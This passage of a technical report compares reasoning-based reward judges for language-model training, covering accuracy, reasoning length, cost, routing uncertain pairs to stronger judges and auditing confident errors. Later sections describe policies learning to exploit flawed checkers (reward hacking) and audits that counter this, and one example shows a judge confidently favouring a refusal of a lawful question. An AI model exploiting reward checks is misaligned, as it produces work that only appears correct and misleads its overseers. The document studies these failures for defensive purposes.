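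| Judge | Starting model | Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B (chat) | Qwen2.5 chat model | 8,700 reasoning traces, 64,000 pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1 32B (long reasoning) | Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 72,000 pairs | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 420,000 pairs | 91.2 | – |
| J1 70B | Llama 3.3 chat model | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 93.3 | 82.7 |
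| Think-J 32B | Qwen2.5 chat model | 707 reasoning traces, 9,800 pairs | 90.5 | 79.8 |

The amount of data varies more than fortyfold across the judges, but their RewardBench scores are within 3 points of each other. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scores higher than any of them. The scores reported in the judges' original papers may also be too high. Zhu and colleagues list the chat version of RM-R1 at 73.1% on RM-Bench, 6 points below the score in its original paper.

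These judgements are not especially long. The long-reasoning RM-R1 averages about 1,000 tokens per judgement. During training, the 8-billion-parameter J1's judgements settled at about 500 tokens for pairwise judgements and 300 to 400 for pointwise ones.

### How the four judges differ

RM-R1 first classifies a prompt as chat or reasoning. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion. The chat version learned to do this from traces written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of the traces reached the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those, given the correct verdict.

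In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone scores answers on relevance, coverage and clarity, and picks the longer list. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, marks the longer list down for including atypical symptoms such as vision loss, and picks the other answer, which matches the label. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so RM-R1 matched the label partly through a factual mistake, a kind of error that a reward based only on the verdict doesn't discourage.

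J1 needed no human preference labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the losing answer to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer was a solution with a wrong final answer. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both orders of every pair because pairwise judges often favour one position, but the bias persisted. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter judge was right on 59% of pairs in a single order but on only 39% in both orders. Rewarding it only when both verdicts were correct raised the latter figure to 44%.

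J1 also has a pointwise version, trained on the same pairs and rewarded when it gave the better answer the higher score. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. Breaking the ties at random would give 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.8% over the two answer orders. For GRPO, the pointwise version is the better choice because it generates less text and needs only one judgement per answer.

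The 70-billion-parameter J1's score of 60.0% on JudgeBench also counts only pairs it judged correctly in both orders. In a single order, it scored 69% or 73%, depending on which order was used, which is closer to Skywork-Reward-V2's 80%.

The Reward Reasoning Models start from models that already reason at length, so their training needed no example judgements. They always compare two answers at a time, so judging a larger group requires a tournament. In a knockout, the winner of each comparison advances, so picking the best of eight answers takes seven judgements. In a round robin, every answer is compared with every other, which takes 28 judgements for eight answers, and the Elo system from chess converts the results into ratings.

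The researchers tested both methods on eight solutions to each problem in the MATH benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter judge picked a correct solution for 90.0% of problems with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings. Voting over eight samples of each comparison raised the knockout's score to 90.4%. Self-consistency reached 86.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 91.7%. The knockout therefore achieved most of the possible gain over self-consistency with a quarter of the round robin's judgements. When the researchers used Elo ratings as training rewards, they compared each rollout with four random opponents, which took four judgements per rollout.

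Think-J uses the least data. Huang and colleagues chose 707 pairs on which a judge had failed at least once in three attempts and used DeepSeek-R1 to generate reasoning for them. They trained the judge on these traces, then with reinforcement learning. The judge outputs which answer is better and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 3, and the reward can depend on both.

Small score differences between such judges are weak evidence that one is better. J1 gives a wrong verdict a reward of 0, while RM-R1 gives it −1, which should hardly matter under GRPO. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with each of these rewards, its RM-Bench scores differed by 2.6 points, probably because of ordinary variation between training runs.

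### Separating training from extra tokens

A fair test of reasoning compares two judges with the same starting model and data, one that reasons and one that gives only a verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* and *RM-R1* both include this comparison. Zhu and colleagues instead had a model give a verdict, reflect on it in writing and then give a second verdict.

| Model and training | Test | Verdict only | With reasoning | Gain |
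|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | RewardBench | 80.2 | 82.2 | +2.0 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | RewardBench | 90.4 | 91.2 | +0.8 |
| RM-R1 32B, 9,000 examples | Average of three benchmarks | 76.6 | 79.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, no judge training | Average of three benchmarks | 71.9 | 73.8 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained to imitate labels | Average of three benchmarks | 76.0 | 76.4 | +0.4 |
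| Qwen3 14B, reinforcement learning | Average of three benchmarks | 79.2 | 82.7 | +3.5 |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the one-token verdict by 7.3 points and reflection added another 3.5, so training provided about two-thirds of the total gain. Reflection added 6.1 points to their finished judge's accuracy, but this overstates the value of the reflection tokens, because the judge's reinforcement learning rewarded only the second verdict and left the first less well trained.

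Reasoning helps a model more if it hasn't been trained to judge without reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models scored 10.5 points higher with thinking switched on than with it off. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised scores by only 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much compute as thinking.

Anugraha and colleagues' results point to a similar effect. Qwen3 14B scored 81.5% on RM-Bench before any training, but 71.2% after they trained it as a judge without reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues got almost the same score, 71.1%, when the untrained model answered with one token, so training without traces probably stopped the model from using reasoning it already had. A developer who turns off a judge's reasoning to save money can therefore expect a large drop in accuracy at first, but may recover much of it by training the judge to give verdicts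 directly.

### Accuracy against length

*RM-R1* tested 14-billion-parameter judges with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy rose with the limit. The researchers trained a separate judge for each limit, so those allowed to reason for longer at test time had also been trained with longer reasoning. The results are useful to someone training a judge for a particular token limit, but they don't isolate the effect of extra tokens at test time.

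*Reward Reasoning Model* used the same trained judge at every reasoning limit. If the judge was still reasoning at the limit, the researchers cut it off and allowed at most 100 tokens for the verdict. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This method may understate how accurate judges can be at short limits, because they had learned to reason for up to 8,192 tokens and an interrupted argument may be worse than a short complete one.

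Letting a judge reason only briefly may not improve its accuracy. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on choosing the best of several options, a task related to judging. Up to 256 tokens of reasoning brought no significant gain, because the model used them to restate the task. Accuracy kept rising beyond 512 tokens and reached 94.8% at 4,096. Most of the improvement came from hard questions that needed several steps.

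Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer thinking did not necessarily make Think-J more accurate, so they did not reward length. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of 1,000 starter traces. It scored 74.2% on RewardBench with the longest traces, 75.4% with random ones and 76.1% with traces for pairs that Llama had judged wrongly. The longest traces were mostly about mathematics and code, so that set lacked variety.

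### Results by domain

The Reward Reasoning Models and their verdict-only controls differ most in the reasoning category of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code.

| RewardBench category | 7B, verdict only | 7B, reasoning | 32B, verdict only | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
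| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |

The gains of 10.5 and 7.4 points in reasoning are far too large to be due to chance on 1,431 pairs. The larger judge's 4-point loss in hard chat could be due to chance, since that category has only 456 pairs, but the smaller judge's 4.8-point loss in safety probably isn't.

Results on RM-Bench show where the ability comes from. Anugraha and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that RM-R1 started from. This model had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but had not been trained as a judge.

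| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B, an older scalar model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Reasoning model 14B, before judge training | 65.0 | 85.4 | 69.0 | 85.1 |
| The same model after RM-R1's training | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 94.1 |
| RM-R1 14B from an ordinary chat model | 75.6 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 93.6 |

The reasoning model already scored 25 points higher than the scalar model in mathematics before it was trained to judge. That training added 5 points in mathematics and almost nothing in code. It added more in chat (7 points) and safety (9 points), where the judge had to learn what people prefer.

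The scalar model's weakness in mathematics and code may come partly from faulty data. *RM-R1* found that in about 30% of the Skywork pairs, mostly in those two subjects, a stray formatting marker appeared only in the rejected answer. A scorer could learn to score answers by the marker instead of by whether the solution is correct.

RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, is an exception to the pattern. With 9,000 training examples, the RM-R1 judge trained on reasoning traces scored 72.0% on RMB, versus 66.9% for one trained only on verdicts. Writing a suitable rubric may help in chat too, although some of the gain could come from the content Claude and o3 added to the traces.

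### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Asking a model to reason before judging can lower its accuracy if it hasn't been trained for the task. When Huang and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to explain its thinking first, its RewardBench score fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, and its safety score fell from 76.5% to 50.8%. The same request changed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score by only 0.1 points.

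Training on reasoning doesn't guarantee a gain either. When Huang and colleagues trained that Qwen model to imitate correct judgements, it scored 79.8% if the judgements included reasoning and 83.5% if they contained only verdicts. Reinforcement learning with reasoning then raised its score to 85.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to learn from its mistakes as well as from good examples. In Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, reflection raised accuracy on JudgeBench by 11.3 points but lowered it on RewardBench by 1.2 points.

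Larger judges sometimes gain less from reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images against specific criteria, found that reasoning gave models of 8 billion parameters a clear benefit. Of two models with about 30 billion, one showed no significant gain, and the other improved on reasoning tasks but got slightly worse on open-ended ones. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off, and found that the larger ones had less room to improve.

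*RM-R1* reports the opposite trend, with larger models gaining more from its training. The findings are compatible because *RM-R1* measured the effect of a whole training programme, while the other studies mostly measured the effect of turning reasoning on.

Reasoning that looks careful can also mislead judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges the reasoning behind the answers they were assessing. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but chains that looked high-quality misled them too. When the policy writes long explanations, training could therefore teach it to make them more persuasive.

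The best-supported explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps when the judge can work out the answer itself. This fits the gains in mathematics and code. It also fits a result in *RM-R1*, where sorting prompts by type and telling the judge to solve reasoning tasks before judging raised its RewardBench reasoning score from 94.2% to 96.3%. Similarly, o3-mini gained much less from extra effort on JudgeBench's knowledge questions than on the benchmark's reasoning questions.

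Overthinking is a more tentative explanation. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that models reasoning at length sometimes abandoned correct answers, and that the best length of reasoning depended on the problem's difficulty. A judge might abandon a correct verdict in the same way, but they did not test judges.

### What a longer judgement costs

In the worked training step from earlier, the 8-billion-parameter judge would cost this much at different lengths of judgement:

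| Tokens written per judgement | Chip time per step | Price at commercial rates, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 190 s | $3,600 |
| 1,000 | 310 s | $5,600 |
| 2,000 | 650 s | $9,700 |
| 4,000 | 1,690 s | $17,900 |

Lengthening a judgement from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens multiplies the price by 3.2 but the chip time by 5.5. Longer judgements have larger key-value caches, so fewer fit in memory at once and the chip must read more data for each new token. Four separate judgements of 1,000 tokens would take about 940 seconds of chip time, and one of 4,000 tokens takes nearly twice that. A developer using its own chips therefore needs the long judgement to outperform a vote among several shorter ones by enough to justify the extra time.

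### Finding the right length

Published curves come from other models and other prompts, so a developer should measure the effect on labelled pairs from the intended job:

1. Collect about 400 pairs for each domain, including some in which the wrong answer is fluent and detailed.
2. Judge every pair with no reasoning, with about 1,000 tokens and with about 4,000, using the same judge and both orders of the answers.
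3. Record the tokens the judge actually writes, since it may stop well before the limit. If it reaches the limit, ask for an immediate verdict and count how often this happens.
4. For each increase in length, count the pairs it fixes and the pairs it breaks.

The last step shows whether a gain is likely to be real:

gain = (fixed − broken) ÷ pairs

standard error ≈ √(fixed + broken) ÷ pairs

The count should treat the two orders of a pair as one result, for example by counting the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. Here is a made-up example with 400 pairs per domain:

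| Domain | No reasoning | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Gain per 1,000 tokens, first increase | Gain per 1,000 tokens, second increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 70% | 84% | 87% | +14 points | +1 point |
| Chat | 76% | 77% | 76% | +1 point | −0.3 points |

Suppose that after the second increase in mathematics, the judge gets 26 pairs right that it had gotten wrong, and 14 wrong that it had gotten right. The gain is 3 points with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. The second increase also adds three times as many tokens as the first. This developer should stop at 1,000 tokens for mathematics and use no reasoning for chat. With 1,000-token answers and the illustrative prices used earlier, the whole test costs about $11 per domain.

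## Sending only uncertain judgements to an expensive judge

Many comparisons are easy, and a small reward model gets them right. Routing uses the small model to judge every pair of answers and sends only the uncertain pairs to a slower, more accurate judge. This works well if most of the small model's mistakes are among its uncertain verdicts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that uncertain verdicts are wrong more often than confident ones, so routing usually works better than sending the same number of pairs at random. But it can't correct mistakes the small model makes with high confidence, because those pairs aren't sent to the slower judge.

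### How a router measures uncertainty

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DeepSeek-R1. They trained the Llama model on about 6,800 pairs of answers that people had compared. It reads a prompt with two answers and outputs a preference and an uncertainty, without writing any text. The router then works as follows:

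1. The small model reads the pair in both orders, and the router averages the results to reduce position bias.
2. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the router uses the small model's preference as the difference in reward between the answers.
3. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the pair and picks a winner or declares a tie.
4. The router converts that verdict into a reward difference of +2, −2 or 0.

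An answer's advantage is its average reward difference from the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the small model puts an answer 0.5 ahead of one rival, 1.0 ahead of another and 0.4 behind a third. Its advantage is then 0.37. If the router sends the last pair to DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1 ranks the answer higher, the −0.4 becomes +2 and the advantage rises to 1.17.

A reward model can be uncertain about a pair of answers for two reasons. The answers may be so close that people disagree about which is better (aleatoric uncertainty), or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). A stronger judge can make up for missing training data, but it can't settle a comparison on which people disagree. Xu and colleagues therefore call DeepSeek-R1 only when the uncertainty is epistemic.

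They measure it with a method called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, which needs only one model. It represents each pair as a list of features φ and computes

uncertainty = √(1 + 10 × φᵀΣφ)

The matrix Σ records how well the training pairs cover each combination of features. The term φᵀΣφ is close to zero if many training pairs had similar features, and large if few did. In a simplified case where all similar pairs have the same features and the model was undecided about each, the uncertainty is 2.2 after 10 similar training pairs, 1.2 after 100 and 1.02 after 1,000. With a threshold of 1.3, a pair would go to DeepSeek-R1 if the training data contained fewer than about 60 similar pairs.

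The small model is pairwise because uncertainty about a single score is hard to define. Only the differences between scalar scores matter, so one model might give two answers 3 and 1 while another gives them 13 and 11. Comparing the two models' scores for each answer would show a disagreement of 10 points, even though both models score the first answer 2 points higher. A pairwise model predicts that difference directly. Comparing score differences across several scalar models would also avoid the problem, but the developer would have to train and run all of them.

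### Accuracy and time on RM-Bench

Xu and colleagues compared their router with one that sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. They ran the small model on four A100s and called DeepSeek-R1 through a remote service that accepted 200 requests a minute.

| Pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain | Time, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
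| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the expensive judge gave 69% of the improvement from sending all of them. Sending the same share at random gave 45%, about what one would expect. Most of the benefit was in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and in code, where it rose from 54.2% to 78.3%. In safety, the small model was already right 91.2% of the time, and routing added only 1.5 points.

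The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge, adding about 0.47 seconds of running time per call, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of calls therefore slightly overstates the benefit of uncertainty routing. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 43% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. Uncertainty routing's advantage was therefore 1.5 points at equal time, compared with 2.5 points when both methods sent 43% of pairs.

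### Smaller gains in trained policies

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train policies on about 19,500 prompts, with four answers per prompt. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

| Source of rewards | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% |
| Small model only | 28.1% |
| Random 18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% |
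| Most uncertain 18% sent to DeepSeek-R1 | 29.8% |

The confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so the gain of 1.7 points from routing could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar test, routing raised the length-adjusted win rate from 25.4% to 26.5%. The researchers didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so their results can't show how close routing came to the gain from using the stronger judge throughout.

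The number of calls was also hard to predict. The same threshold of 1.30 sent 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 on RM-Bench but only 9% in training. A developer should count calls on the policy's own answers before setting a budget.

### One model that reasons only when unsure

CAMEL, the 14-billion-parameter judge that Zhu and colleagues built, does both jobs with one model. It reads a pair and immediately outputs A or B. It then writes out its reasoning and gives a second verdict only if the probabilities of the two letters were close:

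confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

At the default threshold of 5, one letter must be about 148 times as probable as the other (99.3% against 0.7%). This margin is easy to compute but doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so CAMEL will reason about pairs on which people disagree as well as unfamiliar ones.

A judge that has already given a verdict may use its reasoning only to justify that verdict. To discourage this, Zhu and colleagues included every training pair twice, with the first verdict forced to be A in one copy and B in the other. The reward depended only on whether the final verdict was correct. One of the two forced verdicts is always wrong, so in that copy the judge must change its verdict to receive the reward.

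CAMEL's average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 76.8% when it never reasoned, 81.1% with the gate and 82.9% when it always reasoned. The gate kept 70% of the gain from always reasoning. However, the reinforcement-learning model from the previous section, trained without forced verdicts, scored 79.2% with no reasoning, only 1.9 points below the gated judge. It scored 82.7% when it always reasoned, so the forced verdicts may not matter much.

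The best threshold depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues report these results from a separate comparison, in which accuracy at the default threshold differs from the main results by 2 or 3 points:

| Threshold | RewardBench: pairs reasoned about, accuracy | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10%, 93.5% | 17%, 81.3% | 34%, 65.6% |
| 5 | 33%, 94.2% | 41%, 84.9% | 66%, 67.1% |
| 7 | 74%, 94.3% | 76%, 87.2% | 90%, 66.0% |

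Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 nearly doubles the average output on RewardBench, from 298 to 560 tokens, and raises the score by 0.1 points. On RM-Bench, the same change raises the score by 2.3 points and uses about 280 more tokens per pair.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a similar design. The reward model's first token serves as a quick verdict, and a rule based on two confidence measures determines whether the model then reasons.

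### Using agreement between short answers

Disagreement among a model's sampled answers can also indicate uncertainty. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, a model that first writes five short answers in parallel. If at least four agree, it outputs the shared answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best.

On the MATH benchmark, 58% of problems needed no reasoning. The gate reduced compute by about a third, from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion FLOPs, and latency by about the same proportion, from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%, so reasoning about easy problems had apparently introduced some errors. Xue and colleagues state savings of 49% in FLOPs and 62% in latency, but these don't match their measurements.

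Agreement among a model's verdicts is a poor sign that they are correct when the model repeats its mistakes. Take the hypothetical judge from the discussion of voting, which is right 90% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 17% of the time on the other three. Suppose we sample five verdicts per question and accept the majority verdict when at least four agree. We would accept a verdict on 88% of the questions, and 27% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. A single verdict is wrong 32% of the time, so this rule would remove few errors.

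### Passing uncertain pairs to GPT-6

A cascade tries a cheap model first and a more expensive one if necessary. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that starts with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cascade accepts JEV's verdict if its probability, averaged over both orders of the answers, is at least 0.9. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

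| Test pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because JEV was right about some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong, and was confident about many of them. The cascade can save less on JudgeBench because the benchmark's questions on mathematics, code and logic require a judge to work out the answer. In a later test on new pairs of this kind, with stricter thresholds, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

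The gap between two scores from a scalar model can be a much less reliable guide. Li and colleagues replaced JEV with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, accepted its verdict when the scores differed by at least 4, and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. This cascade beat GPT-6 alone by 2.8 points on RewardBench but lost to it by 6.7 on JudgeBench. It accepted only a third of the Skywork model's verdicts on JudgeBench, so GPT-6 must have been about 20 points more accurate than the Skywork model on those pairs, where the scores differed most.

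A developer can choose a threshold by running both judges on about 100 labelled pairs from the intended job. For each possible threshold, the developer works out how much accuracy the cascade loses compared with the expensive judge alone. Li and colleagues pick the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while satisfying

average loss + 1.645 × s ÷ √n ≤ 2 percentage points

where n is the number of labelled pairs and s is the standard deviation of the loss per pair. The added term allows for chance in a small sample. Without it, the chosen threshold lost more than 2 points in 40 to 50% of their simulations. With it, this happened about 5% of the time, and less often still when each kind of task had its own threshold.

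### What routing costs

The expected cost of judging a pair is

cost of the small model + routed share × cost of the expensive judge

At the illustrative prices used earlier, a judge that reads a 500-token prompt with two 1,000-token answers and writes 1,000 tokens costs $0.00325. An 8-billion-parameter model on a rented H100 can read the pair in both orders for about $0.0001. If the router sends 44% of pairs to the judge, the expected cost is

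$0.0001 + 0.44 × $0.00325 ≈ $0.0015

or 47% of the cost of sending every pair. The real saving will probably be smaller, because uncertain pairs tend to need longer judgements. Xu and colleagues' router took 53% of the full running time when it sent 44% of the pairs. Over both benchmarks in the JEV test, the 31% of pairs that went to GPT-6 accounted for nearly all of a bill that was 41% of GPT-6's. Until a developer has measured this, multiplying the judge's cost by 1.2 or 1.3 is a reasonable allowance.

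Pairwise routing also takes a lot of compute when the policy writes many answers to each prompt, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. The table applies the 18% share from Xu and colleagues' training run to 2,048 answers per step and does not adjust for harder pairs.

| Method | Pairs per step | Judge calls per step | Cost of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, 512 prompts with 4 answers each | 3,072 | 562 | $2,200 |
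| Routing, 128 prompts with 16 answers each | 15,360 | 2,811 | $10,900 |
| The same 16 answers, each compared with 4 others | 4,096 | 750 | $2,900 |
| No routing, judge scores each answer once | – | 2,048 | $5,600 |

When each prompt has sixteen answers and every pair is compared, routing uses almost twice as much compute as having the judge score each answer separately. Comparing each answer with only a few others brings routing's compute back below that of separate scoring, but makes the advantages noisier.

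### Confident errors

When the small model is confident and wrong, its verdict enters the rewards without review by the judge. Zhu and colleagues counted these errors at CAMEL's default threshold, then had the judge reason about the same pairs to see how many it would have corrected.

| Benchmark | Verdicts accepted without reasoning | Share of these that were wrong | Errors that reasoning corrected |
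|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67% | 3.0% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 59% | 12.5% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 34% | 22.9% | 8 of 48 |

CAMEL had given each of these verdicts a probability of at least 99.3%. If its probabilities were accurate, at most 0.7% of them would have been wrong.

In one case, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property. CAMEL rated a refusal above an answer about permits, asbestos and demolition firms with high confidence, and reasoning did not change its verdict. In another case, two solutions to a chemistry question differed only in the final step, a fourth root. CAMEL chose the wrong solution with high confidence but switched to the right one when made to reason.

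Elaborate writing can also produce confident errors. Among RM-Bench verdicts to which JEV gave a probability of at least 0.9, Li and colleagues found that 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

Training can make such errors more common. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of flawed answer, and the small model overrates both. One kind looks unfamiliar, so the router sends it to the expensive judge, which lowers its reward. The other resembles the good answers in the training data, so it keeps its high reward. With each update, the first kind becomes rarer and the second more common. The router may then send fewer pairs to the expensive judge, which could look like progress. The routing studies above didn't track confident errors during training, so how often this happens is unknown.

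A small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how a model can learn to exploit a checker's error when nothing catches it. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying it earned full reward. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell.

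### Random and targeted audits

A simple precaution is to send the expensive judge a random sample of the confident verdicts too. Suppose 1,600 verdicts per step are not sent to the judge, 2% of them reward a particular flaw, and the judge recognises the flaw half the time. Auditing 1% of these verdicts adds 16 calls per step and gives about a 96% chance of catching at least one flawed answer within 20 steps.

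The developer would learn about the flaw from these audits, but they would do little to stop the policy from learning it, because 199 out of 200 flawed answers would still get their full reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports experiments in two coding tasks, where a weak checker judged every answer and a strong one audited some of them. Targeted audits brought hacking close to zero, while random audits with the same penalty and budget did not. The targeted audits also used fewer of the strong checker's verdicts.

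The targeted method audits whole groups of answers to the same prompt, starting with the groups in which the fewest answers passed the weak checker. These groups matter because GRPO gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. If a flawed answer is the only one of four to pass, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage is +1.73. If an audit changed its reward to 0, all four rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Changing the reward to −1 instead gives the flawed answer an advantage of −1.73, so the update discourages it as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

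The developer can also keep the audits random but enlarge each correction to make up for the flawed answers that nobody checked. If the developer audits 1% of answers, it multiplies each correction by 100. The updates are then right on average, but individual updates are very noisy. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* found that, in one of the two tasks, these corrections reduced hacking but left the policy 6 to 12 points less accurate on new problems than targeted audits did.

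Nobody has shown that the targeted method works as well for reward models, which give graded scores instead of a pass or a fail. The closest equivalent would be to audit prompts where one or two answers score far above the rest, since those answers have the largest advantages.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes training an auditor to detect answers that exploit the reward model. A policy searches for such answers, and the auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during training. It can learn only from the exploits this policy finds, so a different policy might still discover others.

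*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also used audits in a large training run, regularly checking the agents' work for hacking and using the findings to repair the training tasks. A separate grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of the agents' attempts throughout, but this figure leaves out undetected hacks, and without a comparison run it is unclear how much the audits contributed.

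An audit also finds little if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the small model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared 84 of JEV's most confident errors, on tasks such as grading essays and rating dialogue, with the verdicts of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, against about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Because the models shared JEV's mistakes, cascades from JEV to them mainly saved money. Even with the best possible thresholds, the cascades were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

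GPT-6 corrects many of JEV's mistakes on harder questions, including 60 of its 75 errors on JudgeBench, but mostly where JEV was unsure. Li and colleagues found 2,332 items on which JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1. About 50 of those verdicts disagreed with the benchmark's labels, but on all but 2 of the 2,332 items, GPT-6 and JEV either both matched the label or both missed it. Some of the labels were faulty, but rechecking these items with GPT-6 would have caught almost none of JEV's mistakes.

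At least some audits should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as unit tests, reference answers or checks by people with access to sources. If 5% of the confident verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 400 will estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points. Repeating the sampling during training would show whether the rate is rising.

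## Picking the best answer: more judging or more answers

When a reward model only picks the best of several answers and no training follows, the compute used for judging could generate more answers instead. If a program can compare the final answers, as it can with numbers, self-consistency turns the extra answers into higher accuracy. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same total compute. Self-consistency is more accurate at small budgets, and a small scalar model improves it with almost no extra compute. Written judgements need a large budget, hard problems or a judge much stronger than the policy to do better than self-consistency.

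### Paying for solutions and judgements from one budget

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, used one language model both to solve problems and to judge the solutions. For S solutions and V judgements of each (they call these verifications), the compute is proportional to

cost = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a judgement relative to a solution. One unit is the compute needed to write one solution, so self-consistency, with V = 0, costs S. Their trained judge could write 2,048 tokens and the solver 1,024, which makes λ = 2. A solution with a single judgement then costs as much as three solutions without one.

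| Judgements per solution | Cost per solution | Solutions for 72 units | Solutions for 520 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 72 | 520 |
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 173 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 57 |
| 32 | 65 | 1 | 8 |

With 72 units of compute, making 32 judgements per solution allows only one solution, so there is nothing to choose between. With 520 units, it allows eight. Self-consistency could use the same 520 units to generate 520 solutions, but its accuracy stops rising at around 128 solutions, so the judge may eventually become more accurate as compute increases.

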